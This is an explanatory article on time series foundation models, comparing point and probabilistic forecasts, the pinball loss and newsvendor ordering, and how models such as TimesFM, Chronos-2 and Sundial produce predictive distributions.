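# Probabilistic and point forecasts from time series foundation models, and how predicted distributions are evaluated

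## What is a probabilistic forecast, and what does a point forecast leave out?

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales, the hourly load on a power grid or the monthly rate of inflation. Forecasting means estimating the next values from the past ones. Until recently, forecasters picked a model for each dataset, fitted it to that dataset's history, and refitted it as new data came in. Chen and Wang (2026) note in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that this works badly for short series, which offer little data for fitting a model.

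Time series foundation models are large neural networks that developers train once, on many series from many fields, and that users then apply to new series. The initial training is called pretraining, and applying the model to a new dataset without training on it is called zero-shot forecasting. Chen and Wang compare this with language models, which learn from many texts and then continue a prompt; here the prompt is the history of the new series. They add that series are in some ways harder than text, because they differ in scale, sampling frequency and seasonal pattern, and one set of parameters has to work for all of them.

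The context is the history that the user supplies, and the horizon is the set of future steps to predict. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model with 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The model accepts up to 8,192 past steps and predicts up to 1,024 future steps at once, which for hourly data is most of a year of context and about six weeks of horizon. Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, has 330 million parameters, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares it with classical methods. The announcement of that model, *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), lists retail, finance, manufacturing and healthcare among the fields that have adopted such models.

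Some time series foundation models give a point forecast, which is a single number for each future step. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) names Timer-XL and IBM's TTM as examples. Other models give a probabilistic forecast, which assigns probabilities to possible future values. These forecasts can come as a set of quantiles, the parameters of a distribution, or simulated futures.

### The distribution behind the number

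Take one future step and call its unknown value Y. The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible values of Y, and the cumulative distribution function is a convenient way to write it down:

F(y) = P(Y ≤ y)

The cumulative distribution function F gives, for any value y, the probability that the outcome is no higher than y. The τ quantile, for τ between 0 and 1, is the smallest y at which F(y) reaches τ. If F is continuous, the forecast probability that the outcome exceeds the 0.9 quantile is 10%. A prediction interval is the range between two quantiles. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, and it should contain the outcome nine times in ten if the distribution is right. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses these definitions for every kind of model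 it compares.

Most of what follows uses the example of a warehouse that stocks a spare part. In a given week, demand is 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 units with probability 0.4. The cumulative distribution function F is zero for negative values, jumps to 0.6 at y = 0, stays flat, and jumps to 1 at y = 100. Quantiles are therefore 0 up to level 0.6 and 100 above it. The central 80% interval runs from 0 to 100 and always contains the outcome, so with lumpy data like this, even a perfect forecaster cannot always give intervals that have exactly their stated coverage.

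Where would a pretrained network get such probabilities for a series from outside its training data? *Timestral* (2026), a technical report from the company Mistral on its own family of models, offers a Bayesian reading. Suppose that some unknown process f generated the series. The ideal forecast then averages over all the processes that could have produced the context, each weighted by how plausible the context makes it:

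p(future | context) = ∫ p(future | context, f) · p(f | context) df

A probabilistic forecast reflects both the noise within a process and uncertainty about which process generated the series. Pretraining sets the model's initial range of plausible processes. Too much unpredictable variation in the training series makes the forecasts too wide, even for regular series, and too little makes them too narrow.

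### Which number is best depends on the loss

A point forecast reduces the predictive distribution to one value. The best value depends on the loss, the formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses decision theory to define the optimal point forecast as the value with the lowest expected loss under the predictive distribution.

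For squared error this number is the mean. The expected loss of a forecast a splits into two parts,

E(Y − a)² = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

and since the variance does not depend on a, the best anyone can do is to set a equal to the mean. For absolute error the best number is the median, the 0.5 quantile. The easiest way to see this is through a more general loss that has every other quantile as its answer too.

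That loss is the pinball loss. For a level τ, a forecast a and an outcome y, it is

- τ · (y − a) if the outcome is at or above the forecast,
- (1 − τ) · (a − y) if the outcome is below it.

At τ = 0.9, a forecast one unit too low has a loss of 0.9, and a forecast one unit too high has a loss of 0.1. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, so both forecasts have a loss of 0.5.

To find the minimum, raise the forecast a by a tiny amount and count what changes. With probability 1 − F(a) the outcome lies above a, and the loss falls at rate τ. With probability F(a) it lies at or below a, and the loss rises at rate 1 − τ. The net rate of change is

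(1 − τ) · F(a) − τ · (1 − F(a)) = F(a) − τ

Raising the forecast lowers the expected loss as long as F(a) is below τ, and increases it once F(a) is above τ. The expected loss is therefore smallest at the value of a where F(a) = τ, which is the τ quantile. If F jumps past τ, the minimum is at the jump. If F is flat at exactly τ, every point on the flat stretch minimizes the expected loss, and the convention is to take the smallest. This happens for the spare part at τ = 0.6, where any forecast from 0 to 100 has the same expected loss.

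Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives the calculus version of the argument and traces the idea back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended the idea from a single distribution to a linear model, so that the quantile could depend on other variables. Koenker and Hallock (2001), in *Quantile Regression*, illustrate the method with chief executives' pay, food expenditure and birth weight. Many recent foundation models replace the linear model with a neural network and keep the loss. *Timestral* points out that such a network learns the chosen quantiles of each future step, not the full distribution.

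For the spare part, the expected losses of three candidate forecasts are as follows.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Pinball loss at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 4,000 | 40 | 36 |
| 40 (the mean) | 2,400 | 48 | 24 |
| 100 (the 0.9 quantile) | 6,000 | 60 | 6 |

All three forecasts come from the same, perfectly known distribution, and each is the best under a different loss. The mean is a level of demand that never occurs. Someone who receives only the 40, or only the 0, cannot recover the other two forecasts.

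Point forecasts can mislead as badly in cases less extreme than the spare part. Gneiting simulated a volatile daily asset value, the square of a bell-shaped random variable whose variance changes from day to day, and compared three forecasters over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew the process and forecast the true mean each day. An "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The pessimist's absolute percentage error, a measure businesses use widely, was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's.

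The statistician had not made a mistake. He reported the mean, but the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error is the median, which in this skewed distribution is only 0.455 times the mean. When Gneiting gave a fourth forecaster the same knowledge and had him report the median, that forecaster had the lowest absolute error, 0.86. Under the percentage error, the best policy in this setting is to forecast a number as close to zero as possible, which is not what a business wants when it asks for an accurate forecast. Gneiting recommends either announcing the loss before the forecasters start or asking for a specific summary of the distribution and scoring it with a loss for which that summary is the best forecast. Users of a foundation model that returns one number per step likewise need to know which summary they are getting.

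### Ordering stock when shortage and surplus cost different amounts

Someone who has to act on a forecast usually has a loss already, in money. The standard case is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders a quantity a before knowing the demand Z. Chen and Ma (2024), in *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor*, charge the seller c_u for each missing unit and c_o for each unit left over, so that the bill comes to

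- c_u · (Z − a) if demand matches or exceeds the order,
- c_o · (a − Z) if demand falls short of it.

Dividing by c_u + c_o turns this into the pinball loss at the level

q = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

so the best order is the q quantile of demand, which Chen and Ma call the critical quantile.

Suppose that each missing spare part costs the warehouse 9 and each surplus one costs 1. Then q is 0.9 and the best order is 100, at an expected cost of 60. Ordering the mean, 40, has an expected cost of 240, and ordering the median, 0, has an expected cost of 360. If shortages and surpluses cost the same, q would be 0.5 and the warehouse should order nothing. The best order changes from 0 to 100 when a shortage costs 1.5 times as much as a surplus. An order of 40 is optimal only at exactly that ratio, where every quantity from 0 to 100 has the same expected cost.

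Chen and Ma also express the cost of a wrong order as an area, the integral of q − F(z) between the order placed and the best order. Here F equals 0.6 everywhere between 40 and 100, so the area is 0.3 × 60 = 18. Multiplying this by c_u + c_o = 10 gives 180, the extra cost of ordering the mean instead of the best order.

Adding a safety margin to the mean by a rule of thumb is unreliable, because the right margin depends on how demand varies around the mean. For example, suppose three products all have a mean demand of 40. One sells exactly 40 every week, one sells anything between 0 and 80 with equal likelihood, and the third is the spare part. With q = 0.9, the best orders are 40, 72 and 100, respectively. The median doesn't determine the best order either. The spare part's median demand is 0 whether the occasional customer wants 100 parts or 10, but the best order is 100 in the first case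 and 10 in the second.

In practice, the warehouse doesn't know its demand distribution. A seller with n past demands can order the q quantile of that sample, and Chen and Ma show that the expected excess cost then shrinks at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, depending on the shape of the distribution near the critical quantile. With only a few past weeks of data, neither rate ensures a low excess cost, and a model pretrained on other series might help. Sellers also often know something about the coming week, such as the season or a planned promotion. The best order is then the critical quantile of demand given that information, which is the starting point of *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (2026).

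The developer of a foundation model cannot know these costs, which differ from user to user. With a predictive distribution, each user can read off the quantile that matches their own q, but a model that returns only a fixed set of quantiles limits this choice. A hospital for which a missing dose costs 99 times as much as a surplus one needs the 0.99 quantile. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Forecasts*, warn that a model trained on the levels 0.1 to 0.9 cannot supply it reliably. Chronos-2 includes the levels 0.01 and 0.99, which Ansari and colleagues justify by the importance of rare events in scientific work.

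### Why the forecast line looks too smooth

Point forecasts often look oddly smooth when plotted next to a jagged history. Perez-Diaz and colleagues explain that this smoothness is mathematically correct and not a fault in the model. A point forecast over many steps gives a separate mean or median for each step, and the line joining them is not a likely future under the model.

If demand for the spare part is independent from week to week, a ten-week forecast of means is flat at 40 and a forecast of medians is flat at 0. Actual demand is either 0 or 100 each week, so it never follows the mean forecast, and it matches the median forecast only if all ten weeks are empty, which has a probability of about 0.6%. Uncertainty about timing alone has the same effect. If an order for 100 parts is certain to arrive on one of the next five days, each equally likely, the mean is 20 and the median is 0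 every day, so neither forecast shows the peak of 100 that occurs in every possible future.

For means there is an exact reason. Write D for the change from one step to the next in a real future. Then

E[D²] = (E[D])² + Var(D)

and E[D] is the change in the line of means. The squared changes of a real future are thus larger on average than those of the line, unless the change is known for certain. Rapid ups and downs whose timing is uncertain cancel in the averaging, while a slow trend or a dependable weekly cycle, common to nearly all the possible futures, survives. Medians obey no such identity, and it is possible to construct a series whose median line jumps while most of its futures stay flat, but for ordinary noisy data they smooth in much the same way.

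An engineer who uses the forecast mean as a scenario for testing a power system will test it against a day without spikes. Joining the 0.9 quantiles from each step does not solve this, because the resulting line describes a future in which every step is high. Realistic scenarios require sample paths, which are complete simulated futures that preserve the dependence between steps.

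## Why do some foundation models give only a point forecast?

Most point-only foundation models date from 2023 and 2024, and Google's first TimesFM is the best documented of them. In *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting*, Das, Kong and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 200 million parameters to read a series in patches of 32 values and predict the next 128. They explained that the paper focuses on point forecasting, and they trained the model with squared error, a loss that teaches it to predict the mean of each future value.

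Das and colleagues left probabilistic forecasting to later work because, as they explain in an appendix on limitations, it was "not our main focus" in one of the first attempts at a single foundation model for forecasting. They mention no technical obstacle and did not expect a distribution to be hard to add. For example, they describe giving the network several outputs for each step, each with its own pinball loss, or having it output the parameters of a distribution and maximizing the likelihood of the training data. They added that such losses could be used in fine-tuning, which means training the released model further on new data.

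According to *timesfm 1.0 200m*, Google Research's documentation page for users of the released TimesFM model, the model focuses on point forecasts and does not support probabilistic ones. Its forecasting function nevertheless returned both a point forecast and an "experimental" quantile forecast. Google Research warned that it had not calibrated the quantile heads, the parts of the network that output the quantiles, after pretraining. Users therefore had no assurance that outcomes would exceed the predicted 0.9 quantile 10% of the time. The experiments in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) mainly use TimesFM 1 and 2 and rely only on the point forecasts, although the released versions also offer the experimental quantiles.

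Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Time-MoE, a much larger model with up to 2.4 billion parameters, on the Huber loss. This loss equals half the squared error for misses up to a threshold δ and grows linearly beyond it. They chose it to make the model robust to outliers and keep training stable at a large scale. When they trained the smallest version on squared error instead, its average squared error over six datasets rose from 0.262 to 0.267.

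The Huber loss makes the output harder to interpret, because its best forecast is in general neither the mean nor the median. Take the warehouse's spare part, with demand of 0 (probability 0.6) or 100 (probability 0.4), and a threshold δ of at most 60. At a forecast a below δ, the possible outcome of 0 pulls the forecast down with strength 0.6 · a, and the possible outcome of 100 pulls it up with strength 0.4 · δ. The two balance at

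a = (2/3) · δ

With a tiny threshold δ, the best forecast is close to the median, 0. With a threshold of 30 it is 20, and from 60 upwards it is the mean, 40. Time-MoE's forecast is therefore a compromise between the median and the mean, and how close it is to each depends on δ and the scale of the data.

IBM's Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) are small models, starting at 1 million parameters. IBM Research's *Granite-TimeSeries-TTM-R2 Model Card* covers a collection of separate models, one for each combination of context length and forecast horizon. IBM trained some on squared error and others on absolute error, and each model's name shows which. Unusually, this lets users choose between a forecast of means and a forecast of medians. IBM Research emphasizes small size and speed and states that this version supports point forecasting, but gives no reason for leaving out a distribution.

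### Do the likely reasons hold up?

Other possible reasons are inferences about developers' motives. Of these, only stability has experimental support, and the experiment compares one point loss with another. The slope of the squared error grows with the size of the miss, so a single outlier can dominate a training step. The Huber loss caps the slope at δ. The pinball loss also caps it, at τ on one side and 1 − τ on the other, so a network that learns quantiles has similar protection against outliers. Stability is therefore a reason to avoid squared error, but it does not favor a point forecast over a set of quantiles.

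Predicting quantiles as well would have made the first TimesFM only slightly larger, so simplicity doesn't explain much of the choice to give only point forecasts. The model represents each patch with 1,280 numbers, which its prediction head turns into point forecasts for 128 time steps. Adding eight quantiles per step, with the same hidden layer in the head, would add about 2.6 million weights, a little over 1% of the model.

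Adding quantiles is easy within one output window, but longer horizons are a more serious complication. When the horizon exceeds 128 steps, TimesFM appends its own forecast to the context and continues as if those values had occurred. A quantile head would then ignore the uncertainty from the earlier steps. For a random walk, in which every step adds an independent random change, the correct spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. At step 129 the head would give the spread of a one-step forecast, which is about one-eleventh of the correct spread.

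The benchmarks used at the time did not reward models for predicting a distribution. Das and colleagues scored TimesFM by absolute error on 18 datasets from the Monash archive, 8 from the Darts collection and 4 of electricity-transformer temperatures. Shi and colleagues used squared and absolute error on six datasets, at horizons from 96 to 720 steps. Their comparison included Moirai and Chronos, which output distributions, but scored only their point forecasts. Two models with the same point forecasts would get the same score even if only one of them also predicted an excellent distribution.

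This probably made it easier to choose a point forecast, but it can't be the whole explanation. Lag-Llama, which outputs the parameters of a distribution, appeared in the same month as the TimesFM paper, and two other probabilistic models, Moirai and Chronos, followed within five months. Das and colleagues also cite a 2017 paper on quantile outputs and say they could have used its method. And if they had designed their model around the benchmark, they would have trained it on absolute error, which they reported, rather than squared error.

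Computing time was a fair argument against some kinds of probabilistic forecast. A model that draws sample paths may have to run many times for one forecast, but a quantile model needs only one run. In *PathFM*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count one network evaluation per output block for Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, against 32 per path for the generative model TSFlow. IBM's own later work also weakens the argument. The third generation of TTM has a head for several quantiles, and in the *TTM-R3 Model Card*, Ekambaram, Jati and colleagues report about 7,500 forecasts per second on a graphics processor, compared with 20 to 500 for typical leading models. On an ordinary processor, they report about 180 per second, compared with 1 to 20.

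Perhaps many users need only one number. IBM Research's *IBM’s newest time-series models cover a full range of enterprise prediction tasks* recommends point forecasts for tomorrow's high and low temperature, or for whether a company will hit next week's sales target. It recommends probabilistic forecasts for restocking and for assessing risk exposure. The temperature example is reasonable, but the sales example is a poor one because the company needs to know the probability of hitting its target. If the warehouse wants to sell 30 spare parts next week, the mean forecast of 40 suggests that it will succeed, even though the chance is 40%.

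Users can also add intervals to a point forecast afterwards, based on the size of its past errors. Perez-Diaz and colleagues object that this requires calibration data from outside the model, and that it produces a range with a certain coverage, not the probability of an event. With a forecast of 40, the spare part's errors are 40 or 60 units, so a symmetric 90% interval would run from −20 to 100. This interval always contains the outcome, but it includes impossible values and doesn't show that the most likely demand is 0.

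There is also a case against squared error as a way of training, whatever the user wants to see. For a bell-shaped distribution with mean a and standard deviation σ,

−log p(y) = (y − a)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

If a Gaussian forecast has the same standard deviation σ everywhere, maximizing the likelihood is equivalent to minimizing squared error. Training on squared error therefore treats every series and every future step as equally uncertain, once the model has rescaled the data. If a calm market and a volatile one have the same mean, the same forecast minimizes squared error for both, so distinguishing them does not reduce the loss. Learning that demand will be either 0 or 100, and never 40, does not reduce it either. Learning the spread does reduce a quantile loss, but Yao and colleagues note that a few quantiles only roughly approximate a distribution with several separate peaks.

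### How common were point forecasts?

Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed models published from 2017 to October 2025 and found that two-thirds gave only point or parametric forecasts. A parametric forecast gives the parameters of a distribution for each step. The survey has 53 entries and classifies each model by the richest output it had when it was first published.

| Output | Before 2025 | January to October 2025 | Total |
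|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Parametric | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Quantiles | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sample paths | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The two-thirds figure includes models that give parametric forecasts, which Perez-Diaz and colleagues group with point forecasts because they are interested in whole paths. But a parametric forecast is a full distribution for each step, so the share of models with no uncertainty at all is 28 of 53, or 53%. Quantiles don't describe whole paths either, and if models that give them are also counted, the two-thirds rises to 42 of 53, or 79%.

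Several entries in the list are not foundation models in the sense of being able to forecast new data without training on it. They include PatchTST, iTransformer, TimesNet and TiDE, which all give point forecasts and which Shi and colleagues treat as conventional models that learn from each dataset separately. DeepAR, a parametric model from 2017, is included as a forerunner. The list counts publications, so some model families appear several times. TimesFM has three entries: the original point model, the experimental quantiles that Google had not calibrated, and a point-forecast version from October 2024 that learns from example series in its context.

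Most importantly, the count is dominated by older models, so it is a poor guide to what someone would download today. Only 3 of the 45 entries from before 2025 output quantiles, compared with 4 of the 8 from 2025. The four most recent entries, TiRex, COSMIC, FinCast and Chronos-2, are all quantile models. The list omits TimesFM 2.5, which Yao and colleagues class as a quantile model.

### The move to quantiles

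Developers have since changed the output of most well-known model families. The table combines the classifications by Perez-Diaz et al. and Yao et al. with the developers' own descriptions.

| Family | Earlier output | Later output |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | Point, with experimental quantiles | Nine quantiles (TimesFM-3) |
| TTM | Point (R2) | Several quantiles (R3) |
| PatchTST | Point | Quantiles (PatchTST-FM) |
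| Toto | Parametric | Quantiles (Toto 2.0) |
| Chronos | Sample paths | Quantiles (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2) |

PatchTST needed little change to produce probabilistic forecasts. According to the *Granite TimeSeries PatchTST-FM Model Card*, the original design predates the interest in zero-shot models, and the new version adds a quantile head, a revised training strategy and a much larger training corpus. An article in Red Hat Research Quarterly calls the new model "deliberately unremarkable" and notes that the team took the quantile head from existing literature. But IBM Research reported that the model led the public GIFT-Eval leaderboard on the probabilistic score, among replicable models without data leakage.

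The survey lists no quantile version of two other point models from 2024, Timer-XL and MOMENT, but some of their developers later worked on probabilistic models. Several of the people behind Timer-XL built Sundial, which generates sample paths, and MOMENT's first author, Mononito Goswami, co-authored Chronos-2. The survey lists no later version of Time-MoE.

Yao and colleagues argue that developers have switched to quantile outputs for most recent models because quantiles suit the benchmarks, which compare models by point accuracy and by probabilistic scores for individual steps. GIFT-Eval, for example, approximates its probabilistic score with a weighted quantile loss, so a developer who trains a model on pinball loss is optimizing nearly the same quantity that determines its ranking.

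The history of Chronos supports this view. Its developers replaced sample paths with quantiles, which omit the dependence between steps. They would have had no reason to do this if they had only wanted to tell users more, but they lost nothing by it under per-step scores. However, quantiles are also faster to produce than a large set of paths, which alone could explain the change. Yao and colleagues also have a stake in the question because they are presenting a model whose advantage is its paths.

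Developers give user needs as their reason for offering distributions. Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026), which announced a family of quantile models on 15 October, mentions risk-based maintenance plans and alert thresholds that reflect uncertainty. These needs are real, but they already existed in 2023. Leaderboards began to score distributions only after that, so the benchmark explanation seems likely to be at least partly right.

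### Does a distribution cost point accuracy?

In principle, predicting other quantiles need not make the median forecast worse. A quantile model minimizes the sum of several pinball losses, and each output appears in only one of them. The best value for the 0.5 quantile is therefore the median, whatever other quantiles the model predicts. The outputs can conflict only because they share one network of limited size. The extra outputs might also help, because they force the network to learn about spread.

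The leaderboards show no obvious loss of point accuracy in models that also predict a distribution. TimesFM-3's point forecast is the median of its nine quantiles, according to *Foundation or Formula?*, and Jain and Sen reported that the model ranked first on both point and probabilistic measures on three benchmarks. Six weeks later, Mistral reported the same for Timestral among pretrained zero-shot models. Timestral's largest version has 209 million parameters, about as many as the first TimesFM.

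IBM Research, on the other hand, recommends FlowState-r1.1 for point forecasts and PatchTST-FM-r1 for probabilistic ones. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the two models have different architectures and IBM compared each with a somewhat different group of competitors. The successes of TimesFM-3 and Timestral are not controlled tests either, since newer models also have better data and training methods. A proper test would train the same network on the same data twice, once with a point loss and once with quantiles. The Time-MoE experiment is similar but compares only point losses. The model trained on squared error did worse on squared error, so training directly on the final measure does not guarantee the best result.

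These leaderboards also measure point accuracy by absolute error, for which the median is the best forecast. This gives quantile models an advantage they would not have under squared error.

The difference between mean and median matters to anyone who adds forecasts up. The first TimesFM paper describes a model whose point forecast is meant to be the mean, while TimesFM-3 returns the median. Adding up means gives the mean of the total, but adding up medians generally does not give the median of the total. For a warehouse with 1,000 parts like the one in the example, the expected total demand is 40,000 units, but the median forecasts add up to 0. Averaging the nine quantiles of each part reduces the error. Six of them are 0 and three are 100, so the average is about 33 units per part and the total is about 33,000, which is still one-sixth too low.

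## How do the other models produce a distribution?

Every model that gives a distribution ends up with a cumulative distribution function for each future step. The models differ in what the prediction head, the last part of the network, outputs to define that function. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* distinguishes four types of output.

| Head output | Training loss | Source of the quantiles | Examples |
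|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a chosen family | Negative log-likelihood | A formula, numerical inversion or sampling | Lag-Llama, Moirai 1, Toto 1 |
| Probabilities of value bins | Cross-entropy | Adding up the bins, or sampling | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
| Quantiles | Pinball loss | The output itself | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai 2, TiRex, TimesFM, Toto 2 |
| Sampled futures | Flow matching or diffusion | Sorting the samples | Sundial, TimeDiT |

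### Parameters of a chosen family

A parametric model uses a formula for the distribution that its developers chose before training, and the network supplies the parameters for each future step. Lag-Llama, for example, uses Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its parameters are a center, a width and the degrees of freedom, which set how heavy the tails are. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood,

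−log p(y; θ)

where p is the density, θ stands for the parameters and y is the outcome. The loss is low if the model gave a high density to the value that occurred.

The choice of distribution family determines how strongly an outlier affects training. An outcome ten widths from the center adds 50 to the loss under a normal distribution, but only about 7 under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. A single outlier therefore distorts the parameters much less with the Student's t.

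More data does not correct a wrong choice of distribution family. For example, weekly demand for the warehouse's spare part is either 0 (probability 0.6) or 100 (probability 0.4). The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 49. It gives a 21% probability to negative demand, and its median is 40 instead of 0. A normal distribution has only one peak, whatever its center and width, so it cannot match the two peaks in demand. Perez-Diaz and colleagues find it hard to justify a single family for models that have to forecast arbitrary series.

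A mixture, which is a weighted sum of several simple distributions, is more flexible:

p(y) = w₁ · p₁(y) + … + w_K · p_K(y)

Toto 1, from the monitoring company Datadog, mixes several Student's t distributions. Moirai 1, from Salesforce, mixes distributions from different families. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, list its components as a normal distribution, a Student's t, a log-normal for skewed positive values and a negative binomial for counts. Moirai 1's successor in *Moirai-MoE* (2024) also predicts the parameters of a mixture. A mixture of two narrow peaks with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would describe the spare part almost perfectly.

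But narrow peaks cause problems in training. A normal peak of width σ has a density of 1/(σ√(2π)) at its center. If demand is exactly zero in many weeks, each halving of σ lowers the loss in those weeks by log 2, or about 0.69, without limit. The network can then keep reducing its loss by narrowing one peak instead of improving the rest of the forecast. Liu, Aksu and colleagues (2025), in *Moirai 2.0*, mention this variance collapse as a risk of the likelihood loss, along with exploding variance and unstable gradients under outliers. Adler and colleagues had to replace the negative binomial component of their own mixture head because training did not converge.

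For a simple family, a formula gives any quantile. A mixture has no such formula, so Moirai 1 typically draws 100 samples per step and uses their quantiles. These estimates are crude in the tails. For example, the probability that none of the 100 samples exceeds the distribution's 0.99 quantile is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If a model feeds its samples back in to forecast later steps, the distribution of those steps need not belong to the chosen family.

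### Probabilities over value bins

Some models divide the range of values into bins and predict a probability for each bin, much as a language model predicts a probability for each possible next word. The original Chronos, now usually called Chronos-T5, rounds each value to one of a fixed set of tokens. TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model built for tabular data, outputs a histogram. The training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the bin containing the outcome.

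Bins require no assumption about the distribution's shape, so they can represent two peaks as easily as one. The τ quantile is the point where the probabilities, added up from the lowest bin, reach τ. Suppose a histogram has bins 10 units wide, with a probability of 0.6 in the bin centered on 0 and 0.4 in the bin centered on 100. The 0.9 quantile is then three-quarters of the way from 95 to 105, at 102.5 instead of 100. If the bin probabilities are correct, the error is never more than the width of a bin.

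Narrower bins reduce this error but give the network more probabilities to learn. Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the bins. If demand is 100, a model that put 90% of its probability near 110 has the same loss as one that put 90% near 1,000, as long as both gave the correct bin 10%. The network therefore has to learn from the data that neighboring bins represent similar values. If the bins cover a limited range, the model can't predict values outside it, even when the series grows beyond that range.

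Chronos-T5 is also slow over long horizons because it generates one token at a time. It predicts the probabilities for the next step, draws a value, appends it to the context and repeats. *FlexCast* (2026) reports that in a latency test on one graphics processor, Chronos, Sundial and Time-MoE fell further behind a single-pass model as the horizon grew, because all three call the network repeatedly.

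### Direct quantiles

A quantile model outputs quantiles directly instead of a density. According to Google Research's model card *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, TimesFM-3 predicts in patches of 64 steps. With nine quantiles per step, each patch has 576 numbers. Training minimizes the pinball loss averaged over all steps and quantile levels. Some models add another loss, such as TimesFM 2.0, the version Adler and colleagues tested, which was trained with a combination of pinball loss and squared error.

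A model that predicts quantiles can be trained on a scale that compresses extreme values. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of the context from each value, divides by the standard deviation and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which compresses large values roughly as a logarithm does. Ansari and colleagues compute the pinball loss on this scale and reverse the transformation afterwards. The result is still the right quantile because an increasing function preserves the order of values. If a model learned the mean on the compressed scale instead, reversing the transformation would generally not give the mean of the original values.

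The pinball loss's capped slope limits the effect of outliers, but it shows only the direction of an error, not its size. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toto 2.0* that this makes the usual optimizer, AdamW, less effective, so they replaced it with a newer one, NorMuon, for most of the network's weights.

### When quantiles cross

The network outputs each quantile as a separate number, and the loss does not force the numbers into increasing order. A model might predict 95 for the 0.8 quantile and 90 for the 0.9 quantile. This would mean that demand has an 80% chance of staying below 95 but a 90% chance of staying below 90, which is impossible. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) points out that quantiles that are out of order may not define a valid distribution.

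The simplest fix is to sort the numbers, as Toto 2 does at the time of forecasting. Sorting cannot make the pinball loss worse. If the lower level τ₁ has the forecast a and the higher level τ₂ has a smaller forecast b, swapping them lowers the total loss by

(τ₂ − τ₁) · (a − b)

whatever the outcome turns out to be. In the example this is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Sorting makes the forecast valid, but the crossing was a sign that the network was unsure of the shape of the distribution there, and sorting does not change that.

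The model in *$t_0$* (2026) instead uses a head whose quantiles cannot cross. It computes them as a running sum, and each step passes through the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive, so every quantile is higher than the one before. For the spare part, the correct quantiles at levels 0.1 to 0.6 are all 0. The model can't make them exactly equal, but it can make the gaps too small to matter.

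### The fixed grid of levels

A quantile head predicts only the quantile levels its developers chose. The $t_0$ model has five (0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9). Moirai 2 and Toto 2 have nine, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. TimesFM-3 also has nine. Chronos-2 has 21, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 0.01 and 0.99. A grid of 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, would be finer in the middle but would reach no further into the tails than Chronos-2 does.

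Users who need a quantile level between two predicted levels have to interpolate. Chronos-2 does this linearly, which works well for smooth distributions but badly for lumpy ones. On a nine-level grid, the spare part's 0.6 quantile is 0 and its 0.7 quantile is 100, so linear interpolation puts the 0.65 quantile at 50, when the correct value is 100.

Interpolation cannot give quantiles outside the grid. Suppose a second part has a demand of 0 with probability 0.6, 100 with probability 0.35 and 1,000 with probability 0.05. Its quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 are the same as the first part's, so even a perfectly trained nine-level model would give both parts the same forecast, although the 0.99 quantile is 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second. The training loss has no term for the 0.99 quantile, and the nine predicted quantiles imply only that it is no lower than the 0.9 quantile.

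Someone could extend the forecast by assuming a shape for the tail, but this means choosing a distribution family, which a quantile head was supposed to avoid. The result then depends mostly on that choice. For example, if the median is 0 and the 0.9 quantile is 10, the 0.99 quantile is about 18 under a normal distribution and about 28 under a Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

### Generated samples

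Sundial outputs neither a formula nor a list of quantiles. It generates possible futures, using a method called flow matching that gradually turns random noise into data. In the standard form of the method, each training example combines a real future y with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · y

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x_t moves in a straight line from the noise to the real future, with velocity y − ε. The network is trained with squared error to predict this velocity from x_t, t and the context. To generate a new future, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps until t = 1, so different starting points give different futures.

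Squared error teaches the network to predict a mean, but the samples still vary because the network learns the mean velocity at each position, and this changes along the way. For the spare part, the starting noise contains no information about demand, so at first the velocity at every point leads toward the mean, 40. Further along, higher points are more likely to be heading to 100 and lower ones to 0, so the velocities diverge. The lowest 60% of the starting points end at 0 and the other 40% at 100.

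This also explains why the method needs several steps. The initial velocity is 40 − ε, so a single full step from ε would end at ε + (40 − ε) = 40. Every sample would therefore be 40, and the model would produce only a point forecast.

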